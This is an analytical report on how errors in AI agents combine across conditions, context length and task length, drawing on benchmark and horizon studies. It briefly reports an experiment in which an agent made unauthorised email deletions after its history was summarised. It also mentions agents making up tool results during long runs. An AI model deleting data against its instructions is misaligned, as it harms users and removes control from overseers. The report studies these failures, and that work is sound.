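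VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. If two conditions both affect the outcome and their effects on probability add, the probability ratios cannot also multiply, and vice versa. Without a named scale, then, a finding that two conditions "interact" means little more than that both affect the outcome.

Benchmarks usually report success rates, and multiplying success rates gives a different prediction from multiplying error rates. In the example, condition A cuts the success rate from 90% to 80%, so the agent keeps 8/9 of its successes, and condition B leaves it with 7/9. Multiplying 90% by both fractions predicts a success rate of 62%. This is a 38% error rate, which is even lower than the additive prediction. Multiplying odds gives the same prediction for errors and successes, because a condition that multiplies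 the odds of an error by 2.25 divides the odds of success by 2.25.

### Choosing a scale

When outcomes are rare, it is easy to choose among the multiplicative rules, but not between multiplying and adding. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to multiply or add, and lung cancer in smokers exposed to asbestos is a standard example. In data that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce, the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding predicts 1.5% and multiplying predicts 5.8%, so multiplying comes closer. But *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses another study, in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. Adding predicts 30.9 and multiplying predicts 221.3. The observed 43.1 was significantly below the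 multiplicative prediction and statistically compatible with the additive one.

The best scale also depends on the decision. An engineer who can remove condition A from only some of an agent's runs should choose the runs where this prevents the most failures. If the error rate with both conditions is 50%, removing A prevents 20 failures per 100 runs where B is present (50% falls to 30%) and 10 per 100 where B is absent (20% falls to 10%), so the engineer should start with the runs where B is present. Ratios would favor the runs without B, because A doubles the error probability there but multiplies it by only 1.67 when B is present. For this reason VanderWeele and Knol recommend checking the additive scale even when the analysis uses ratios.

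Forecasting, by contrast, needs a number that stays the same from one situation to the next. If a condition triples the odds of an error on every task, it multiplies the probability of an error by less as the tasks get harder: by 2.99 when that probability starts at 0.1%, by 2.5 at 10%, by 1.67 at 40% and by 1.25 at 70%. A reader who mistakes an odds multiplier for a probability multiplier will overestimate the harm. Medical journals have had this problem too. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) warns that an odds ratio can substantially overstate the ratio of probabilities when the outcome occurs in more than 10% of patients. Of the 193 randomised trials with a yes-or-no main outcome that it examined, 24 reported an odds ratio, and in five of those the odds ratio differed from the ratio of probabilities by more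 than 100%.

Researchers can often find a scale after the fact on which an interaction disappears. Berrington de González and Cox call such interactions removable, and caution against removing them with a scale that nobody can interpret. No rescaling that keeps higher error rates above lower ones can remove an interaction in which the effect changes direction, as it would if noise increased errors among rested people but reduced them among tired ones.

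### Averaging over unlike tasks

Even if a condition multiplies the odds of error by the same factor on every task, the average error rates can suggest a different factor. Suppose that half of a benchmark's tasks have an error probability of 1% and half have one of 40%, and that a condition triples the odds of error on all of them. The error probability rises to 2.9% on the easy tasks and 66.7% on the hard ones, so the average rises from 20.5% to 34.8%. Converting these averages to odds gives 0.258 and 0.534, a ratio of 2.07 rather than 3.

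The multiplier of 2.07 comes from averaging the tasks' probabilities before computing the odds, and no individual task has that multiplier. Daniel and colleagues explain that the curve relating the probability before the condition to the probability afterwards bends downwards, so the average of the results is lower than the result for a task with the average starting probability. The gap is larger when the tasks differ more. In their example, baseline probabilities range from almost 0 to almost 1, and an odds ratio of 10 for every individual shrinks to about 1.6 for the group. Averaging over a group also shrinks hazard ratios.

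The measured multiplier also depends on the mix of tasks. If 90% of the tasks were hard instead of half, the same tripling would appear as a multiplier of 2.69. Two laboratories could test the same agent under the same condition and report different multipliers just because their benchmarks contain different shares of hard tasks.

Averaging across tasks can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose conditions A and B each triple the odds of error on every task in the half-and-half benchmark, and together multiply them by 9, so the odds rule holds exactly for each task. The average error rates are 20.5% with neither condition, 34.8% with either one and 47.0% with both, but applying the odds rule to the first two averages predicts 52.5% with both. A researcher with only the averages would wrongly conclude that the second condition does less harm once the first is present.

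Ratios of probabilities don't shrink in this way. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives an example in which an exposure doubles the risk of a disease from 20% to 40% in men and from 10% to 20% in women. The risk ratio is 2 in each group and in the whole population. The odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women. For the whole population it is 2.43, or 2.50 after adjusting for sex. Pearce considers this difference trivial and notes that it nearly vanishes for rare diseases. Agent benchmarks are a harder case, because they often combine tasks that an agent almost always solves with tasks that it usually fails. The probability ratio doesn't solve this problem if it varies between tasks. In the half-and-half benchmark it is 2.94 for the easy tasks, 1.67 for the hard ones and 1.70 for the average, which is close to the hard-task figure because hard tasks account for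 most of the errors.

A statistical model can avoid these distortions by giving each task its own baseline. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* for 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They model the log-odds of success in each run, with separate terms for the task, the language model, the scaffold and the pairings among them.

### Floor and ceiling effects

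An agent that already fails a task every time cannot do worse under pressure, so this ceiling effect makes a harmful condition look harmless. A floor effect occurs when errors are rare. An agent with a true error probability of 0.1% will usually make no errors in 100 runs. If it makes none in the baseline runs and two under an adverse condition, the observed ratio is undefined because the baseline count is zero.

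Psychologists met the same difficulty in experiments on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers a hypothetical experiment in which the share of correct answers falls faster in one group than in another as the delay before the test grows. Whether the first group forgets faster depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus draws four possible relationships. The first group forgets faster than the second under two of them, at the same rate under one and more slowly under the other. If researchers know only that better memories produce more correct answers, they can safely interpret only interactions in which the order of the results changes.

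Working with odds reduces these effects because it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, but it doesn't remove them. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, perhaps because a required file is missing, and the agent has an error probability of 10% on each of the rest. Its overall error rate is 28%. If a condition triples the odds of error on the solvable tasks, their error probability rises to 25% and the overall rate to 40%, but the overall odds rise by a factor of only 1.71. Dropping the impossible tasks restores the factor of 3, but researchers have to run each task repeatedly to identify them.

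Domingue (2022) found that a mismatch between the statistical model and the scale of the outcome can also produce interactions that do not exist. Hardy and colleagues avoided treating yes-or-no results as if they followed a bell curve, because that approximation is especially misleading near the floor and ceiling.

### Testing the rules with factorial experiments

In the two-by-two example, all four rules fit the ordinary runs, the runs with only A and the runs with only B, and their predictions differ only for runs with both conditions. Studies that each vary one condition therefore cannot show which rule is right, however many there are and however precise they are. The test requires a factorial experiment, which covers every combination of the conditions' levels, ideally with the same tasks and the same agent throughout. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes the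 medical version, in which patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither, and the definition of "no interaction" depends on whether effects are measured as risk differences, risk ratios or odds ratios.

Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for controlled experiments. *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules* (Busemeyer and Jones, 1983) examines a common practice in psychology of measuring two causes, such as ability and motivation, without manipulating them, then testing whether their product improves a regression's predictions. The product can seem to matter even when only one cause has an effect, if that effect is nonlinear and the two causes are correlated. Errors in measuring the causes can also hide a real product effect. The first problem could arise in logs of agents at work. If context length does no harm up to some point and then does a lot, and vague requests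 tend to produce long sessions, the logs may show an interaction between vagueness and length that a controlled experiment would not.

Public leaderboards leave out many combinations of model and scaffold. For USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, Hardy and colleagues analysed data on 13 models and two scaffolds. The data cover 14 of the 26 possible pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. They also had few repeated runs of the same task with the same model and scaffold, so they could not distinguish a three-way interaction from chance.

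Even a complete experiment needs many runs. If 100 runs with both conditions present give an error rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which nearly covers the range from adding to multiplying probabilities. The odds and hazard rules differ by only 4 points in the example. For that gap to be twice its standard error on the log-odds scale, each of the four cells would need more than 4,000 independent runs. The rules' predictions differ more under stronger conditions, as long as those conditions don't push the error rate to its ceiling.

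### Criteria for a fixed multiplier

A fixed multiplier is useful if someone can measure it once and then apply it elsewhere. Researchers should name its scale before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick whichever scale fits. On that scale, the multiplier should stay the same in three respects:

- **Across tasks.** The condition should have the same effect on easy and hard tasks, measured task by task.
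- **Across models.** A multiplier measured on one model should predict the effect on another.
- **Across other conditions.** The effect should be the same whether the remaining conditions are ordinary or adverse.

A condition can meet one of these criteria and fail another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains (2026)*, a joint testing exercise, found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, significantly lowered one model's success rate and had no detectable effect on another's. If the second model is truly unaffected, its multiplier is 1 on every scale, so no change of scale can make the two models agree. The scaffold's effect also varies between models. Hardy and colleagues measured how similarly the same models rank under two scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement, and found values from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks.

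No real multiplier will be perfectly constant, so the size of the prediction error matters more than whether a statistical test detects an interaction. If the odds rule predicts a 49% failure rate and the agent fails in 50% of its runs, the rule is good enough for almost any purpose. But if the agent fails in 80%, the rule leaves out something important, even if each condition's multiplier was accurate on its own.

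## Do longer contexts make agents less accurate?

Longer contexts have made language models less accurate in most controlled experiments. The effect ranges from no loss to near-total failure, depending on the model and the task. Among the strongest models of late 2026, longer contexts hardly reduce accuracy on simple recall, and the clearest remaining losses are in tasks that require tracking many items.

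"Context length" usually covers four changes that happen together as an agent works. The context gains tokens, much of the new text is irrelevant to the current step, the information the agent needs ends up further back, and there may be more items to process. Each change could have its own effect on errors, so the most useful experiments vary one and hold the others constant.

### The number of tokens

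In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. The problems involved adding three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). In a separate request, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word, to check that it could still find everything. With MMLU problems extended to 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

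The filler in that test was essays, which might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model's calculations skipped it and only the distance between the information and the question grew. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens, and the factor by which the odds of an error rose.

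| Task | Llama accuracy | Odds of error | Mistral accuracy | Odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | × 36 | 66.0% → 32.0% | × 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% → 66.5% | × 3.1 | 64.5% → 49.4% | × 1.9 |
| MMLU | 62.8% → 41.7% | × 2.4 | 53.8% → 42.0% | × 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% → 7.3% | × 17 | 34.8% → 26.9% | × 1.5 |

The factor of 36 is imprecise because Llama made so few errors on the short sums, but no plausible correction would bring it near 2.4. Models do not normally receive anything like a gap of 30,000 masked positions, so the masking itself may cause some of the errors.

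Larger commercial models were less affected. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o made no errors in adding variables and lost 7 to 8.5 percentage points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on GSM8K. Claude lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its figures may be unreliable because two of its four rows of results are identical, which suggests a copying error. Du and colleagues also did not test whether the commercial models could recite the problems. The evidence that length alone reduces accuracy is therefore strong for two small models and mixed for the larger ones.

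### Irrelevant and misleading text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) uses "distractor" only for irrelevant text that resembles the answer. One test asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week, and one distractor was a college professor's advice to write every day. Across 18 models, one distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with more harm in longer inputs. Chroma also tested the models on 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Claude models often declined to answer from the full history, in one case wrongly stating that the dates were missing.

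Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts do harm. It also presents most of its results as charts without giving the numbers. Academic tests only partly support its findings. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared kinds of distractor in inputs of about 20,000 tokens, so length could not explain the differences. Only one of its comparisons with unrelated filler had a confidence interval that excluded zero. In that comparison, Claude's accuracy was 11 points lower with distractors in the same format as the answer than with unrelated filler. The analysis excludes failed calls, which made up about 35% of Claude's calls at this length.

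*GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over graphs hidden in long inputs, found no obvious effect from changing the type of surrounding text, such as essays, code or Wikipedia articles. None of these resembles a wrong answer the way the professor's advice does, so the result does not contradict Chroma's. It suggests that the subject of the filler matters little if nothing in it could be mistaken for the answer.

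Accuracy also falls faster with length when the question is worded less like the text that answers it. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, hides a sentence that shares few words with the question. For example, the question asks who has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum (which is in Helsinki). *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000 on NoLiMa, but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on an ordinary question-answering task. In Chroma's own test, accuracy also declined faster with length when the question and the answer were less alike.

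### The position of the information

Early long-context models used information at the beginning or end of an input better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". The effect is weaker or absent in some later tests. Chroma placed the answer at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. But when models had to copy a long run of repeated words containing one different word, they placed that word correctly most often when it came early.

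Longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when the relevant information is well placed. Du and colleagues moved the information to the end of the input, directly before the question, and put 30,000 blank tokens in front of it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

### The number of items

A longer document often gives a model more work to do as well as more text to read. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) separated the two by asking models to find a run of words in alphabetical order in a list of about 128,000 tokens. Using shorter words fit more of them into the same number of tokens, so models had more words to search without a longer context.

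In another test, Jain and Velingker kept the list and the answer the same and changed only the request. They asked models to find either one sequence of words that met certain conditions or all such sequences, although the list contained exactly one. A model asked for all of them must check the whole list to be sure it has missed none. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all the sequences, so for them the amount of checking matters even when the context does not change. Claude Opus 4.6 improved substantially, which does not fit the paper's general conclusion that performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder.

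This may explain why accuracy still declines with length on some benchmarks but no longer does on others. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a standard test mostly of finding information. On OOLONG-synth, a newer benchmark, GPT-5.4 began to do worse when documents exceeded about 40,000 tokens. The paper's explanation is that a single model has too many items to track, but longer documents in this benchmark contain both more items and more tokens, so the result does not show which of the two caused the decline.

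### Web agents with long histories

Most of these experiments asked a model a single question. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested agents that act on live websites. They split each of 56 tasks into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, an agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". The researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

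In Chung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while that of o4-mini, which reasons at length before it acts, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises the result as a fall from 40–50% to below 10%, which is true of only some of the models. The results also don't clearly support its explanation that agents failed mainly because they lost the objective and repeated useless actions, rather than because they failed to retrieve the earlier information. Chung and colleagues counted retrieval as successful if the agent returned to the right website, and for three of the four models the most common outcome was that it never did. GPT-4.1 never returned to it in 72% of runs. Many agents carried on with the last unrelated task in their history.

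The experiment also changed the page where the agent started, not only the length of the context. After inserting the unrelated records, the researchers moved the agent to the page where the last record ended, while agents without inserted records did not start from an unrelated page. Part of the fall may therefore come from starting on the wrong website, and the size of that part cannot be determined from the comparison.

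### Frontier models in 2026

Later models have much less trouble with simple recall from long inputs. *LEAPS* (2026) found that commercial models mostly reach the top of the scale on such tests with inputs of 512,000 tokens. *GraphNIAH* tested a harder task with inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% at all three lengths tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000. Neither change was statistically significant, although an 11-point loss would matter to users if it were real. The shortest input was 200,000 tokens, so the comparison would miss any loss of accuracy that occurs at shorter lengths.

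The most relevant evidence for agents comes from *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven current models through programming sessions of 101 to 115 turns. It planted facts during the sessions and asked about them up to 90 turns later. Without summarisation, the context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. Recall of the facts stayed at ceiling for every model. Six of the seven also followed standing instructions, such as ending each reply with a particular line, in more than 99% of replies. Muse Wonder followed them in 78%.

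The same models repeated the sessions with tools that let them shorten their own context. If a long context seriously harmed performance, the models that shortened it should have completed more of the difficult programming steps. GPT-6 Astra kept its context small and completed 71 of 80 steps, compared with 76 when the context grew freely. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored a few percent lower. On a harder set of sessions both improved, while Claude Fable 5.1 lost 11% of its score. With three sessions for each setting, most of these differences could be due to chance. The results are consistent with length having a modest effect in either direction, but not with a collapse like GPT-4.1's.

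Less is known about how the newest models perform on tasks with many items. The OOLONG-synth and word-list results come from GPT-5.4 and models of similar age, which are older than the models Busch and colleagues tested.

### Why length might cause errors

Researchers have proposed three main mechanisms, which could all operate at once.

One way longer contexts can reduce accuracy is by diluting attention. To produce its next token, a model gives every earlier token a relevance score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score s receives a weight of eˢ divided by the sum of the same expression for all tokens. Suppose the needed token has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. The needed token receives about 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 18% among 100,000. It has the highest score in both cases, but in the second, most of the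 information the model passes on comes from the other tokens. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn larger gaps between scores, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Second, similar items interfere, because a sentence that resembles the answer also gets a high score. If one distractor in the example scores 9.5, the needed token's weight among 1,000 others falls from 96% to about 61%. A longer text is likely to contain more near-matches, and one that scores higher than the right answer is enough to mislead the model.

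The third explanation is that most training texts are short, so a model has seldom had to connect a question with information tens of thousands of tokens earlier. It is therefore poorly trained to make such connections, even when the text in between contains no distractions.

In the masking experiment, the filler tokens received no attention weight, so they could neither dilute attention nor interfere with the task, but accuracy still fell. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler, compared with only 19.4 with blank space. Dilution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Du and colleagues favour the training explanation.

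A second test of the training explanation is to change how a model represents position. STRING replaces the position values for long distances with ones that are common in training. In the query-guided modulation paper, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa by 1.3 points at 4,000 tokens and 9.5 at 32,000, as the training explanation predicts. Qwen3-4B's gain was largest at 8,000 tokens and then shrank, which fits the explanation less well. The paper's own method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy much more, to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, but accuracy still fell to 29.1% at 32,000.

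Experiments that altered the models provide direct evidence for the training explanation, though only in small open models. The evidence for interference comes from models' behaviour. Similar distractors lead some models to wrong answers, and Chroma found that two of its four distractors accounted for most of those answers. Dilution follows from the arithmetic of attention, but none of these experiments isolates its contribution to errors. Nobody outside the companies that make the frontier models can run the masking test on them, so it is unclear whether better training, more reasoning before answering or something else has made them more robust.

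### Summarising and trimming

If a long context reduces accuracy, shortening it works well when the model can identify what it needs. Du and colleagues had Mistral first recite the relevant information and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on accurate recitation, because the model can't use anything it left out. Chung and colleagues avoided that risk by keeping the full history and adding a summary relevant to the current task. At 150,000 tokens, this brought modest improvements for three of their models.

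Cruder trimming can lower accuracy more than the extra length does. LLMLingua-2 compresses a text by deleting words it rates as unnecessary. In the ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.4% of questions correctly from the full 64,000 tokens and 46.6% from the compressed version. This drop of about 25 points is larger than the 15-point drop when the full text grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

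Agents face the same trade-off with their own histories. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly small or older, on the same series of operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.6 with the full history and by about 2.0 with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But shortening the history also removed the model's record of its earlier work, and the harm from losing that record could have outweighed a benefit from the shorter context. The experiment therefore supports avoiding careless trimming more strongly than it supports the conclusion that length is harmless.

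In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a coding agent running on Qwen3.6 also scored higher with larger context windows across 169 tasks. However, the researchers tested the window sizes one after another, so other changes between the tests could have contributed.

Current models write better summaries, at least when someone tells them what to keep. In Busch and colleagues' sessions, the instructions required summaries to keep facts from the user and standing instructions, and almost all of these survived. The researchers also cite earlier work in which users' side constraints survived compaction only about 17% of the time. The kind of instruction may explain part of the difference. If an agent must end every reply with a set line, each reply repeats a reminder of the rule, but a ban on deleting emails doesn't affect the agent's output until it is about to delete one.

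Scaffolds can also shorten an agent's history without rewriting it. Busch and colleagues report that Lindenbauer and others replaced old tool results with placeholders but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. On a set of software repair tasks, these agents solved as many problems as agents with model-written summaries, at half the cost.

### A multiplier, a curve or a threshold

A fixed multiplier for each doubling of context length is more plausible than a single multiplier for "long context", because none of the evidence supports applying the same multiplier at 8,000 tokens and at 800,000. The fixed multiplier per doubling works in one case, the ordinary question-answering task. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on that task rose from 13.6% at 4,000 tokens to 28.6% at 64,000, and multiplying the odds of an error by 1.26 at each doubling reproduces the three rates in between to within about 1 percentage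 point. The same factor fits Qwen3-4B to within about 2 points.

The factor of 1.26 per doubling does not carry over to another task. On NoLiMa, going from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens multiplied the odds of an error by 2.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 10.6 for Qwen3-4B, compared with the 2.0 expected from that factor. For both models, each doubling had a larger effect than the one before. The effect also differed between the web agents, with the long history multiplying the odds of failure by about 3 for o4-mini and 29 for GPT-4.1. Their failure rates rose by similar factors, 1.5 and 1.8, only because GPT-4.1 failed almost every time with the long history.

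Other results look like thresholds. In *LEAPS*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored between 83% and 89% on one group of tests at every length up to 64,000 tokens, then 52.6% at 128,000, so testing only up to 64,000 tokens would have given no warning of the drop. On another group, its score declined steadily from 75.1% at 8,000 tokens to 19.9% at 128,000.

An agent's scaffold can add its own threshold, the context length at which it summarises the history. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, all the unauthorised deletions came after the history was summarised, when the context was short again. An error model based only on current context length would therefore class those steps among the safest in the run.

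## Do longer tasks fail more often than their number of steps predicts?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but the evidence does not show that they fail more often than the number of steps predicts. A wrong step makes the next step much more likely to be wrong, so errors cluster in fewer runs and leave more runs free of errors than independent errors at the same average rate would. Most measurements also express task length as the time a person needs, which depends on difficulty as well as the number of steps.

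The simplest prediction comes from a constant hazard, which gives the agent the same chance of failing in every step or minute. Success then halves with each fixed addition of length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

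S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, regularly estimates h for new models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. Skilled contractors attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time of their successful attempts, though METR has to estimate it for some tasks. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures human time rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people and take fewer actions.

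Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so that a single number describes how an agent's success declines with length. The constant hazard then determines every other horizon. For an 80% success rate:

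1. Set 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8.
2. Take logarithms, which gives t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5.
3. The result is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The predicted 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the predicted 99% horizon is about a seventieth, which would be 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

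METR's own curve has a different form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In METR's curve, the odds of failure are (t/h)^β, so each doubling of task length multiplies them by 2^β. Horizons of 15 and 59 minutes imply a β of about 1, so each doubling roughly doubles the odds of failure. Ord's curve follows a hazard rule instead, under which each doubling squares the chance of success. The table compares the two curves.

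| Task length | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 80% |
| the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 11% |

The curves differ most for tasks much longer than a model's horizon, and there are few such tasks for current models. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged task set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. Since May 2026 it has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

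Any value of h soon goes out of date as well. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If the hazard is constant, a tenfold longer horizon means a tenth of the hazard on the same task.

### Is the hazard constant?

Human success rates do not fit the constant-hazard curve well. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would therefore predict a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the data may combine people of different ability, with the most able accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

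By 2026 Ord had given up the constant hazard for agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. The evidence came from fitting a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the constant-hazard curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under a constant hazard. The agent also completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

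However, Zhao proves that such curves cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. The agent completes 58% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete 1% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them easy.

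METR's results for GPT-5 show how much success rates differ between tasks of similar length. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every task had the same constant hazard, the model would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each of these tasks, and it would succeed six times out of six on at most 7% of them.

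Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task, which the average success rate alone does not. If two tasks have the same constant hazard, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. This holds even when hazards differ between tasks, as long as hard tasks are equally common at every length. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 45% of one-hour tasks and succeeds once on 45% of two-hour tasks. Two short successes are less likely than one long success if the hazard falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

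Zhao applied this test to METR's individual runs and found no model with a demonstrably falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the hazard appeared to rise. This result held when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which reduces the risk that a shared server fault made their outcomes agree. In the second release, it held for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that people had been timed on, the result held for none of ten models. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon for succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding once, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

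These results could also occur without a rising hazard. Zhao's test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If two-hour tasks are instead harder throughout, the hazard can appear to rise even though it is constant within each task. METR's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they don't include the same task at different lengths.

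### Human time and agent steps

Tasks that take people equally long can require very different numbers of agent steps. *Beyond pass@1* tested 10 open models on 396 tasks, split evenly across three kinds of work and four lengths. The models completed 23,392 runs in two scaffolds. The study's main score gives partial credit for each subtask completed, and the table shows average scores in the simpler scaffold.

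| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The software score halved, while the document processing score hardly changed. This is likely because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person equally long. A fixed multiplier per hour of human time would therefore be wrong for at least one of these task types.

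The longer software tasks were also harder. The shortest include correcting a single off-by-one error, and the longest include converting a program from Python 2 to Python 3. The scaffold also stopped a run after 70 steps, after 120,000 input tokens, or when the agent had made the same call three times within six steps. The step and token limits affect long tasks most, so they may account for some of the decline.

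*Beyond pass@1* concludes that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors at each step were independent. For Qwen3 30B, it assumes that the 30–120 minute tasks have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Raising the model's 75.8% success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power gives a prediction of 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on the 30–120 minute tasks. Mistral 24B, for instance, completed 62.6%, compared with a prediction of 29.5%. On the 5–30 minute tasks, which the study treats as having twice as many steps as the shortest, six models did worse than predicted and four did better. These results do not support a general rule that success falls faster than predicted. They also do not show that errors are independent, because differences in difficulty within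 each length class raise success above such predictions.

The study also cites early failures as a sign that one error leads to another. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed one subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But an agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so harder tasks explain the increase at least as well.

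### Meltdowns and memory

Some long runs end in what *Beyond pass@1* calls a meltdown, in which the agent loops, contradicts itself or makes up tool results. The study counts a run as a meltdown if the agent's tool calls become more varied and include at least four different tools in five consecutive calls.

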